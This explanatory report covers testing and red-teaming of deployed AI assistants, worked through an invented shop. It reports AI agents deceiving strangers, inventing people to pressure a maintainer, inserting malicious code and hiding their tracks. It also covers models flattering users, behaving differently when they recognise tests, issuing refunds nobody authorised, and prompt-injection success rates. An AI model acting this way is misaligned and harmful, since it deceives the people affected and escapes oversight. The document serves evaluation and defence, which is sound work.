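The shop could run some of these tests on its assistant, mainly by chatting with it while posing as different users, such as a journalist, a supplier or an employee of the provider. Text completion and user sampling require control over the exact input format, which a provider's API may not allow.

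### Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

Anyone who can edit the system prompt can change a model's behaviour in minutes, without retraining it. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X, including one about a baseball player's statistics. In a statement, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces this part of the statement.

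xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but said that it "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, change its reviews and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, according to an article on SpaceDaily. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, as The Decoder noted in *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

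All of this comes from xAI, and outsiders had no way to check who made the change or whether anyone had approved it. Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. xAI's statement confirms that the instruction existed, but a model usually has no information about who wrote its prompt, so Grok's answer isn't evidence of who was responsible.

A second incident, in July, is harder to classify by origin. Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content, and that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). If xAI chose the directive but didn't want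 this result, the behaviour was emergent. In the May incident, by contrast, someone apparently wanted Grok to raise the subject it did, though perhaps not in reply to unrelated questions, such as those about baseball.

The May problem lasted for a few hours, so a weekly scan would probably have missed it. A company can detect this kind of change more reliably by checking the prompt itself. The shop could store a hash of the approved prompt, a short code computed from the text, which changes if anyone edits the text. A small program could compare this with the hash of the prompt the application is sending and alert staff if they differ. Someone who can't edit the prompt should control the program, or the same person could alter both.

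The shop should also ask the live assistant a few harmless questions every hour and check whether its answers bring up unrelated subjects. This could catch an approved change with an unexpected effect, which comparing hashes would miss. Customers have less information, and a published prompt helps them only if the assistant is using it.

### DarkBench and product decisions

No alert will go off if the company approved the behaviour. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested for dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users against their own intentions, often for profit. They used language models to help write 660 prompts meant to provoke such behaviour, then sent each prompt once to each of 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google. Three other language models judged the replies.

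| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 1% to 64% |
| User retention | Encouraging a false sense of friendship | 77% | 41% to 97% |
| Sycophancy | Dishonestly reinforcing the user's beliefs | 13% | 1% to 32% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Presenting itself as a person | 35% | 1% to 76% |
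| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% | 15% to 86% |
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rewording it | 79% | 52% to 94% |

Overall, an average of 48% of the test conversations contained a dark pattern. The prompts were adversarial, so this figure doesn't estimate how often dark patterns appear in ordinary conversations. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The judges may also have been biased, since the Gemini judge rated Google's models more favourably on brand bias than the other two judges did.

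Kran and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their claim that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. They examined replies, not training instructions or company documents, and a model can favour its developer's products for other reasons. GPT-4 had the highest rate of brand bias, but its training data may have contained more praise of OpenAI than of its competitors. Developers also teach models facts about themselves, which could make a model more likely to mention its own maker. Harmful generation is an even weaker sign of intent, because most developers try to prevent it.

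The test could also miss real product decisions, because Kran and colleagues couldn't systematically test the private system prompts of commercial chatbots. A company might well use those prompts to tell a chatbot to promote its products or keep users talking.

A more controlled test could rule out some innocent explanations. The shop's assistant might recommend the shop's own kettle because it is cheap and has a good guarantee. A tester could write descriptions of two kettles, ask which is better, then swap the brand names and ask again. If the assistant keeps choosing whichever kettle has the shop's name on it, product quality isn't the reason. The tester could then put the same questions to the model without the shop's prompt or software. If the preference disappears, it probably comes from one of those.

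Even this would not show that anyone at the shop wanted to mislead customers. Evidence of intent would be in the prompt's change history and in messages between the people who approved it. If they saw the swap test results and kept the instruction anyway, it would be hard to call the bias an accident.

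## Testing for behaviour that nobody intended

Testers can write a probe for a behaviour only after someone has noticed and described it. They can then record the behaviour and rerun the same probe after every change, which programmers call regression testing.

Anthropic (2026) describes how a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to try to change his mind. A tester working from a list of coding faults would have checked whether the agent's code worked, but probably not how the agent responded to rejection.

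### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

People sometimes know about a threat mode in general but have no test for it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

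OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no results from retraining the model without each change in turn.

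The update went through four kinds of check before launch.

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use prepared questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality | Generally good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | No separate result published | The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
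| Expert testers chatting with the model | Some said that it "felt" slightly off | Sycophancy was not on their list, and some worried more about tone and style |
| A/B test, which compares users' reactions to the new and old versions | The small group who tried it seemed to like it | Users may like a model that agrees with them |

The A/B test was weak evidence because, like the training, it relied on what users liked at the time. A model that had learned to please people would tend to do well on both.

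The model scored well, but a few testers had doubts. OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But the launch process lacked a sycophancy test backed by someone prepared to delay the launch if the model failed.

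After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to that process. It also promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain updates early. The new evaluations should catch a repeat of the same fault, but hands-on testing and early trials are more likely to find a different one.

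The shop could therefore require that when an employee says a new version of the assistant feels wrong, someone turns the complaint into ten test conversations before the version goes live, however good its scores are. The shop should also be careful with customer ratings, since customers will give five stars to an assistant that pays them money they aren't owed.

### Emergent misalignment after fine-tuning

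GPT-4o's sycophancy was fairly directly connected to a reward for pleasing users. Emergent misalignment is stranger because the bad behaviour can appear in subjects that the training didn't cover. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so insecure code alone doesn't explain it. The models may have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant quietly harms the person it is helping.

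Emergent misalignment varies a lot from one question to another. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the models' activations, the internal activity that an input produces, for the evaluation questions before any narrow fine-tuning. They found that these activations could predict how well aligned the answers to those questions would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training prompts and evaluation questions in similar directions, which may be why training on one subject affects others.

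With white-box access, a tester might use this before training starts to choose the questions most at risk. The tester would still need to ask them, because a prediction about a group of questions can be wrong about any one of them. The team also tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task. None gave clearly better alignment while fitting the training data equally well, so a deployer shouldn't count on solving the problem by adjusting the schedule.

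Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model on old chats, including some in which staff put customers off with false excuses. Testing the new assistant only on returns would miss any broader effect. The shop should ask the original and fine-tuned models the same questions, several times each, on subjects unrelated to returns, such as health, money and personal disputes. Some of the questions should use the format of the training chats, in case the behaviour appears only there. The shop should compare results question by question, because a good average can hide a few terrible answers. It should also repeat its older tests for scam messages and prompt injection, since fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety training.

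If the fine-tuned model does worse, the shop can remove the chats with false excuses and train again. If the problem goes away, that is evidence that those chats caused it, although two training runs can also differ by chance.

### Automated behavioural auditing with Petri and Bloom

Anthropic argues that possible behaviours are far too numerous and complex for researchers to test by hand, and it has built AI agents to do part of the work. In October 2025 it released Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, as open-source software. Petri is closer to automated red teaming than to an independent audit, although it is described as an auditing tool.

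At the shop, a Petri test would work like this:

1. A tester writes a brief in ordinary language, such as "find out how the assistant treats a distressed customer whose claim arrives one day late".
2. An auditor model plans the test. It writes a system prompt, plays the customer and changes its approach as the target replies.
3. The auditor also simulates the surroundings. If the target asks to look up an order, the auditor invents the record, and if the target issues a refund, the auditor invents the confirmation.
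4. A judge model reads the whole conversation and scores it for behaviours such as deception or sycophancy. The tester then reads the worst-scoring conversations.

The brief specifies a situation but not what the target will do in it, so the test can reveal behaviour the tester didn't expect. But the judge's list of behaviours still limits what the judge reports. If goodwill payments aren't on that list, the judge may give a good score to a friendly conversation in which the assistant gives money away, so the shop should also read some conversations that scored well.

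Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, takes a description of one behaviour, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, and estimates how often it appears. A tester could use Petri to look for odd behaviour, then use Bloom to measure how common that behaviour is.

In its first tests, on 14 models, Petri elicited deception as well as whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing on its own initiative (The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*). Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a version of the tool on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its public release. In January, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) announced 70 new scenarios and changes meant to make the tests harder to recognise. Version 3.0, which followed in May, separated the auditor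 from the target so that researchers can adjust each independently (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic also handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so the tool is less closely tied to a company whose models it compares with competitors'.

Petri's auditor deliberately creates awkward situations, so the share of its conversations that go wrong doesn't estimate the share in normal use. Its simulated tools also show only what the target model asks for. If the model requests an improper refund, the shop still has to check on its test copy whether the real refund function would pay it.

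### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness can distort the results of all these tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or worse if it concludes that its actions in a simulation can't do harm.

Researchers can measure this ability by asking the model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They gave each record to a model and asked up to five questions about whether it came from an evaluation. The record's score is

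*P*(eval) = (1/*K*) × Σ *vₖ*

where *K* is the number of questions and *vₖ* is 1 if the model's answer to question *k* indicates a test and 0 if it indicates real use. A model that gives four "test" answers out of five produces a score of 0.8.

The researchers then calculated AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best in its family.

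Both the questions and the records affect the result. Questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each. Models tended to judge conversations written by Claude as more like real use, whichever model was judging. Which model wrote the conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores for real use, enough to change how models ranked. An AUROC of 0.89 measures how well the model can tell tests from real use when someone asks. It isn't the share of tests that the model spots while taking them, and a model may never raise the question by itself.

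A model's written reasoning can show that it recognises a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They treat the rate of such remarks as a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that the company also examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29% of conversations from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that the model considered the possibility of a test without saying so. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the rates as "significant, and not always verbalized".

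Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour enough to matter. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two models to avoid covert actions such as lying or secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' reasoning, and fell when they added such remarks (The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts a case from one of Anthropic's reports in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

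Testers have tried to make their tests more realistic. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a setting that AISI built on top of Petri for this purpose and used to test three Claude models. The shop could start by removing obvious clues, such as a customer called Test User or an order number of 12345. It could then mix its test conversations with real ones, remove personal details, and ask the model which ones are tests. If the model can tell, its explanations may show what to fix. If it can't, the shop has removed at least the clues that the model would mention when asked.

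A provider can also look in a model's activations for signs that it recognises a test, or change the activations to try to suppress that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and others in which such a change made a model behave more as it would in deployment. The provider would still need to check that the change hadn't altered anything else.

Monitoring real use avoids much of the problem, though it finds some faults only after they have caused harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviours only once its own staff were using the model under monitoring. Before then, long tasks on a live network had been difficult to test in a short review. A small internal trial also allows real use to be monitored, with less at stake. For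 example, the shop could let only its own employees use a new version for a week.

A model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic describes cybersecurity tests in which it told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet.

### AISI's cyber test of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test that had effects outside the simulated network it ran on. Agents had to solve a security challenge on the network, for example by finding a protected piece of data. AISI tried seven models on two versions of the network, for 122 runs in total. It later found that in 10 of those runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

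| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

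AISI's security team discovered the incident because its general monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Nobody had built monitoring for the test itself. A detector that checked only whether the agent had solved the challenge would have recorded nothing unusual.

Overall, agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the conditions differed from normal deployment. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to infer that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with complete instructions. The public can't buy the models in the form that AISI tested.

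The usual confidence limits wouldn't apply even to repeats of the same test, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate on the challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one sustained effort. The five models with no recorded actions averaged only about nine runs each, too few to conclude much about them. The incident does show that an agent pursuing an ordinary goal can turn to deceiving strangers without anyone suggesting it.

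AISI (2026) published a follow-up on 23 October that examined why Mythos 5 attacked the project. The results are evidence that the model did not simply mistake its target for a simulation. The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and let it continue, then edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out, or wrongly decided that the target was simulated. The evidence is inconclusive because the reruns were themselves tests and the model may not have believed the edited summary.

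Anthropic also replayed the incident from one point in the record. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The replays started after the agent's earlier attempts had failed, so the 83% isn't comparable with the 9 runs in 43. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test. Without a way to tell which, a lower rate on the same test is only weak evidence that a newer model is safer.

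### Goodwill refunds, from log entry to probe

The shop's assistant has much less freedom than AISI's agents, but it can still find an unexpected way to satisfy a customer. In this invented example, an employee checking payments notices a $6 refund on a $40 kettle that the customer never sent back. In the chat log, the customer complained about a late delivery, and the assistant apologised and refunded 15% "as a gesture of goodwill". The returns policy doesn't provide for this payment, and nobody had told the assistant to offer it.

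The refund function allowed the refund because the order was recent enough to return, but it didn't check whether the kettle had come back. The shop's existing probes also missed the improper refund because they only look for orders that fall outside the policy.

The employee searches the payment records for partial refunds with no matching return and finds 31, all from the two weeks since a manager added a line to the system prompt about leaving unhappy customers satisfied. The new line may have caused the refunds, but the provider could also have changed the model during that time. To test whether the line is responsible, the shop runs the old and new prompts on the same day, against the same model version.

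| Stage | What the shop does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Writes 20 complaints about late deliveries, some angry and some polite, and sends each 10 times to the test copy | 26 goodwill refunds in 200 attempts with the new prompt, 1 in 200 with the old one |
| Define success | Counts any payment without a recorded return or an employee's approval; counts promises of money separately | The 26 payments, plus 9 promises that the assistant did not carry out |
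| Add legitimate cases | Includes damaged goods, for which the policy allows a partial refund | The assistant handles 48 of 50 correctly |
| Repair | Rewrites the line in the prompt and makes the function demand approval for other partial refunds | The assistant requests 3 refunds in 200 attempts and the function pays none |
| Keep | Adds the complaints to the fixed set that runs after every change | A regression test for goodwill refunds |

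The single refund under the old prompt suggests that the tendency was already there and that the new line made it much stronger. The register should therefore classify the behaviour as emergent, with the prompt change as a contributing cause. The promises need a separate count because the new check in the refund function can't stop them, and a customer may expect the shop to honour one.

The shop should hold back some complaints while rewriting the prompt, in case the new wording works only on the familiar ones.

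The new probe also covers only money. An assistant that has learned to calm people down with refunds might also offer discount codes, free delivery or a longer returns deadline. The shop doesn't yet know whether any of these happens, so it could have an auditor model play a series of unhappy customers and record everything of value that the assistant offers them.

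## Comparing a scan with red teaming

The shop's fixed probes missed the goodwill refunds because nobody had thought to look for them. Red teamers try to find such faults before customers do by choosing each test based on the result of the last one.

### A red-team exercise from scope to repair

Suppose the shop hires four people to spend two weeks attacking a test copy of its AI assistant.

| Step | What happens at the shop | Can a scan replace it? |
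|---|---|---|
| Scope | The shop chooses the version to test, forbids contact with real customers and decides what would count as a serious finding | No; a scan needs the same decisions |
| Threat model | The team lists who might cause harm, what they know and what they can reach | No |
| Recruitment | The shop looks for people who understand fraud, customer service and language models | No |
| Exploration | The team tries attacks and follows up odd replies | Partly; a scan can try known attacks and variations on them |
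| Recording | The team saves prompts, replies, tool calls and settings | Mostly; a person still has to explain why a result matters |
| Reproduction | Someone repeats each successful attack on a fresh test copy | Yes, once the team has written a rule for success |
| Repair | Developers fix the fault and test it again | Only the retest |

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) proposes questions for organisers to answer at each stage of an exercise. Beforehand, organisers should state which version they are testing, what protections it already has, why they chose this threat over others and how much risk they would accept. Afterwards, they should name the person responsible for each repair and explain how they will check that it works.

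*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends building the threat model by starting with a possible harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The shop might start with an improper refund and find that a false email, an altered help page or a confused customer could each lead to one. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone deliberately elicits it.

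Who does the red teaming affects which faults turn up. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises on models including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Two of the developers' exercises lasted six or seven months. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. If the shop paid its team for each successful attack, it might get forty versions of the false email and nothing about privacy.

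### What Microsoft automated and what it left to people

Microsoft's AI Red Team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Testing so many products entirely by hand became impractical, so the team built PyRIT to automate some of the work. Automation also lets the team repeat an attack enough times to estimate how often it works. People still decide which risks matter, combine weaknesses in different parts of an application, and recognise harms for which no test exists.

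In one operation, a red team looked at how a chatbot replies to users in distress, such as someone who has lost a loved one. The team had no established test for this, so it began writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. A scan could later apply some of those guidelines, although Bullwinkel and colleagues found language-model judges less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

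Other operations were closer to scanning. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The team also found an outdated component with a well-known type of weakness in a video-processing application. An ordinary software scanner might also have caught it.

These lessons come from practitioners' experience, and Microsoft maintains PyRIT. The paper doesn't compare the same products with and without automation, so it is weak evidence of how many faults each approach would miss.

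### Manual and automated attempts on the same challenges

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a public site with 30 challenges in which people attack protected language models. In many of the challenges, users try to get the model to reveal a secret. They could type messages by hand or write programs to send them.

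The success rates treat each user's work on one challenge as a single case. There were about 6,600 cases.

| How the user worked | Cases | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | About 6,300 | 47.6% |
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both | 187 | 63.1% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |

Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the gap isn't simply due to people automating the easier ones. But on many challenges only a few users automated anything.

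Users chose their own method, which could explain much of the gap. Someone who can write a program to attack a model probably knows more about models, and is more determined to win, than someone who types a few messages and leaves. Suppose experienced users solve 70% of challenges and everyone else solves 45%, whichever method they use. If only experienced users automate, and they account for a tenth of the manual cases, the success rates would be 70% with automation and 47.5% by hand. Automation has no effect in this example, yet the gap is almost exactly the one that Mulla and colleagues found.

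The way the researchers identified automation could also distort the comparison. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and most sessions with ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and language models to sort the less obvious ones. People who gave up or succeeded almost at once therefore usually counted as manual. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded, so the extra attempts alone would raise an automated session's chance of success.

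People who succeeded by hand were faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automation. Mulla and colleagues point out that this is also partly a selection effect, because few people would write a program for a challenge they can solve in a couple of minutes.

"The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming" suggests that people should come up with ideas and programs should try variations on them. This is sensible, but the paper's results don't establish it. Users who combined manual and automated attacks did worse than those who only automated, perhaps because many switched methods after getting stuck. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the security company that runs Crucible and offers a platform for automated red teaming. A fairer test would randomly assign people of similar skill to each method and give everyone the same amount of time.

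### The public agent competition of 2025

A much larger exercise ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to get AI agents to break their rules. Gray Swan AI hosted the competition, whose sponsors included AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, with repeated successes against all 22 models.

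Automated judges gave the first verdicts, and AISI's experts could settle appeals. Participants had a reason to appeal rejected attacks but not wrongly accepted ones, so the success count may be somewhat too high.

The results support testing the shop's inbox early. Attacks hidden in material that the agents read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. The gap is large, although this wasn't a controlled comparison because participants chose which attacks to try.

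The organisers then selected 4,700 attacks from the successful submissions and tried them on 19 models. With a single attempt per behaviour, the models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours. Within 10 to 100 attempts, most models broke the rules for nearly all of the behaviours. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. Because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked, an ordinary attacker using new ones should expect lower rates.

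Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* after a second competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a more vulnerable model, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5. Some of the transfer may have occurred because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another.

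If the shop changes models, it should rerun the attacks that worked on the old one. Switching to another model from the same developer may not help much, because related models had similar weaknesses in the 2025 competition.

Many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model, so a red team should repeat an attack before reporting how serious it is. The results also depend heavily on who is on the team. Four of the five most widely reusable attack templates each came from a single person, and a team without that person might have missed the template. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no clear point at which participants ran out of successful attacks, though many successes were variations on earlier ones.

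Dziemian and colleagues also cite research in which attackers adapted to a defence with a reported attack success rate of 0% and got past it. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence of safety against attackers who can keep adjusting their attacks.

### When an agent chooses and runs the tests

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an AI agent from Dreadnode that does much of a red teamer's technical work. An operator gives it goals in ordinary language. The agent then chooses attacks, writes the code to run them, scores the replies and produces a report.

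The researchers tested it on Llama Scout, a mid-size model from Meta, with 68 goals involving harmful or biased content. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks without the operator writing any code. Each attack could include several tries, for a total of 7,727. The paper reports a success rate of 85%, but its breakdown of outcomes supports a lower figure.

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
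| Full jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

The 85% comes from dividing 573 "findings" by 674 attacks. Of those findings, 152 are low severity, and the other 421 match the total number of full jailbreaks and partial successes, so the 85% appears to include 152 attacks that the same paper counts as refusals. About 60% is a better estimate of the share that fully succeeded, provided the judge was right.

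That judge was the same language model that wrote the attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can overestimate severity, and their platform lets people correct the verdicts. Someone would need to check a sample of the Llama Scout results before relying on even the 60% figure.

Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that Llama Scout dates from April 2025, so the result doesn't reliably show how the agent would do against the leading models of 2026. Dreadnode has a commercial interest in the paper's claim that agents reduce the work from weeks to hours. The researchers didn't compare the agent with human experts, and they say a comprehensive assessment would take days.

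Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, new kinds of attack, and deception that depends heavily on context. The agent also sometimes refused to prepare tests because its underlying model treated the operator's request as harmful, which could leave gaps in the most serious categories. The work also did not reach the repair step. Dheekonda had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before publication or checked whether later versions of Llama Scout resisted the attacks.

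The agent is more flexible than an ordinary scan because it can adjust its attacks to the target's replies. But in this test its goals came from a ready-made dataset. If the shop used it the same way, the agent would probably miss the goodwill refunds unless someone had made them a goal. The shop would also need time to review the results, because a person has to decide which findings matter in a particular application. The Llama Scout test produced 232 findings labelled critical.

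### Whether red teaming can support assurance

Assurance means giving someone good reason to believe a system is safe enough for its purpose. Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming is too loosely defined to provide assurance by itself, and that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but achieve little.

One study found no agreement on who should do red teaming, what they should look for, or what should happen afterwards. Across the 104 research papers it reviewed, the term covered everything from people typing prompts to programs searching automatically. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later reviewed 23 red-teaming resources and found that 18 could run tests directly on a target, which can amount to scanning.

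All six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only three produced public examples of that behaviour, and none disclosed the full cost. If a business reads that a model "underwent red teaming", it therefore can't tell whether this involved an hour of a crowdworker's time or seven months of expert work.

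Even a well-documented red-teaming exercise may be hard to repeat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that results can depend on the team's members and instructions, the number of rounds of attack, and the tools that the model under test can use. It also warns that failing to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low. Automating the work could make it more repeatable, but *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists current limitations that include fragile evaluators, narrow coverage of subjects and languages, and difficulty in modelling realistic attackers.

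A successful attack may also be poor evidence about how well protected a system is overall. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test's value as evidence depends on how well it distinguishes between competing hypotheses, rather than on how often attacks succeed. Suppose a skilled team finds a way into 99% of badly protected systems and 95% of well-protected ones. A success multiplies the odds that a system is badly protected by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. A failure is much more informative because it multiplies the odds that the system is well protected by 0.05/0.01, or 5. The shop could still repair the fault that a successful attack revealed.

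Feffer and colleagues still recommend red teaming, but alongside other evaluations and with fuller reporting. In every exercise they examined, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also note that detailed instructions can steer testers away from unexpected faults, while vague ones can produce findings of little practical use.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, put much of the blame on companies that call narrow tests of a model red teaming. They argue that structured, automated testing could do much of that work. A red team should also question a system's design before anyone builds it, which at the shop could mean asking whether an assistant that reads strangers' email should be able to issue refunds at all. Majumdar and colleagues add that red teaming is only for show if nobody tracks the findings, fixes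 the problems and checks that the fixes cause no new ones.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends borrowing a practice from conventional security, where the red team and its host share responsibility for the outcome. The red team must demonstrate a fault and argue fairly for its importance, and the host must work with the team on a remedy. In a passage that Chouldechova and colleagues quote, Anthropic describes a more modest role for red teaming, as qualitative work that can come before automated, quantitative tests.

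Better records and follow-up would answer much of the criticism about accountability, but an open-ended search still wouldn't measure how often a system fails. Anthropic's description therefore seems the most defensible. The shop can rely on a red team's report as evidence that particular faults exist, then write probes to measure how often they occur.

### Dividing the work at the shop

| | Scan | Red team |
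|---|---|---|
| Question | Do the listed faults occur, and how often? | What else could go wrong? |
| People | A developer to build it and someone to check the detectors | People who know the attacks, the business and its customers |
| Cost | Mostly staff time at the start; later runs are cheap | Skilled staff time for every exercise; developers rarely publish the full cost |
| Repeatability | High, if the target, prompts and settings stay the same | Low for the search as a whole; the team can retest individual findings |
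| Coverage | Many variations of the faults on its list | New faults and combinations, but only those the team has time to explore |
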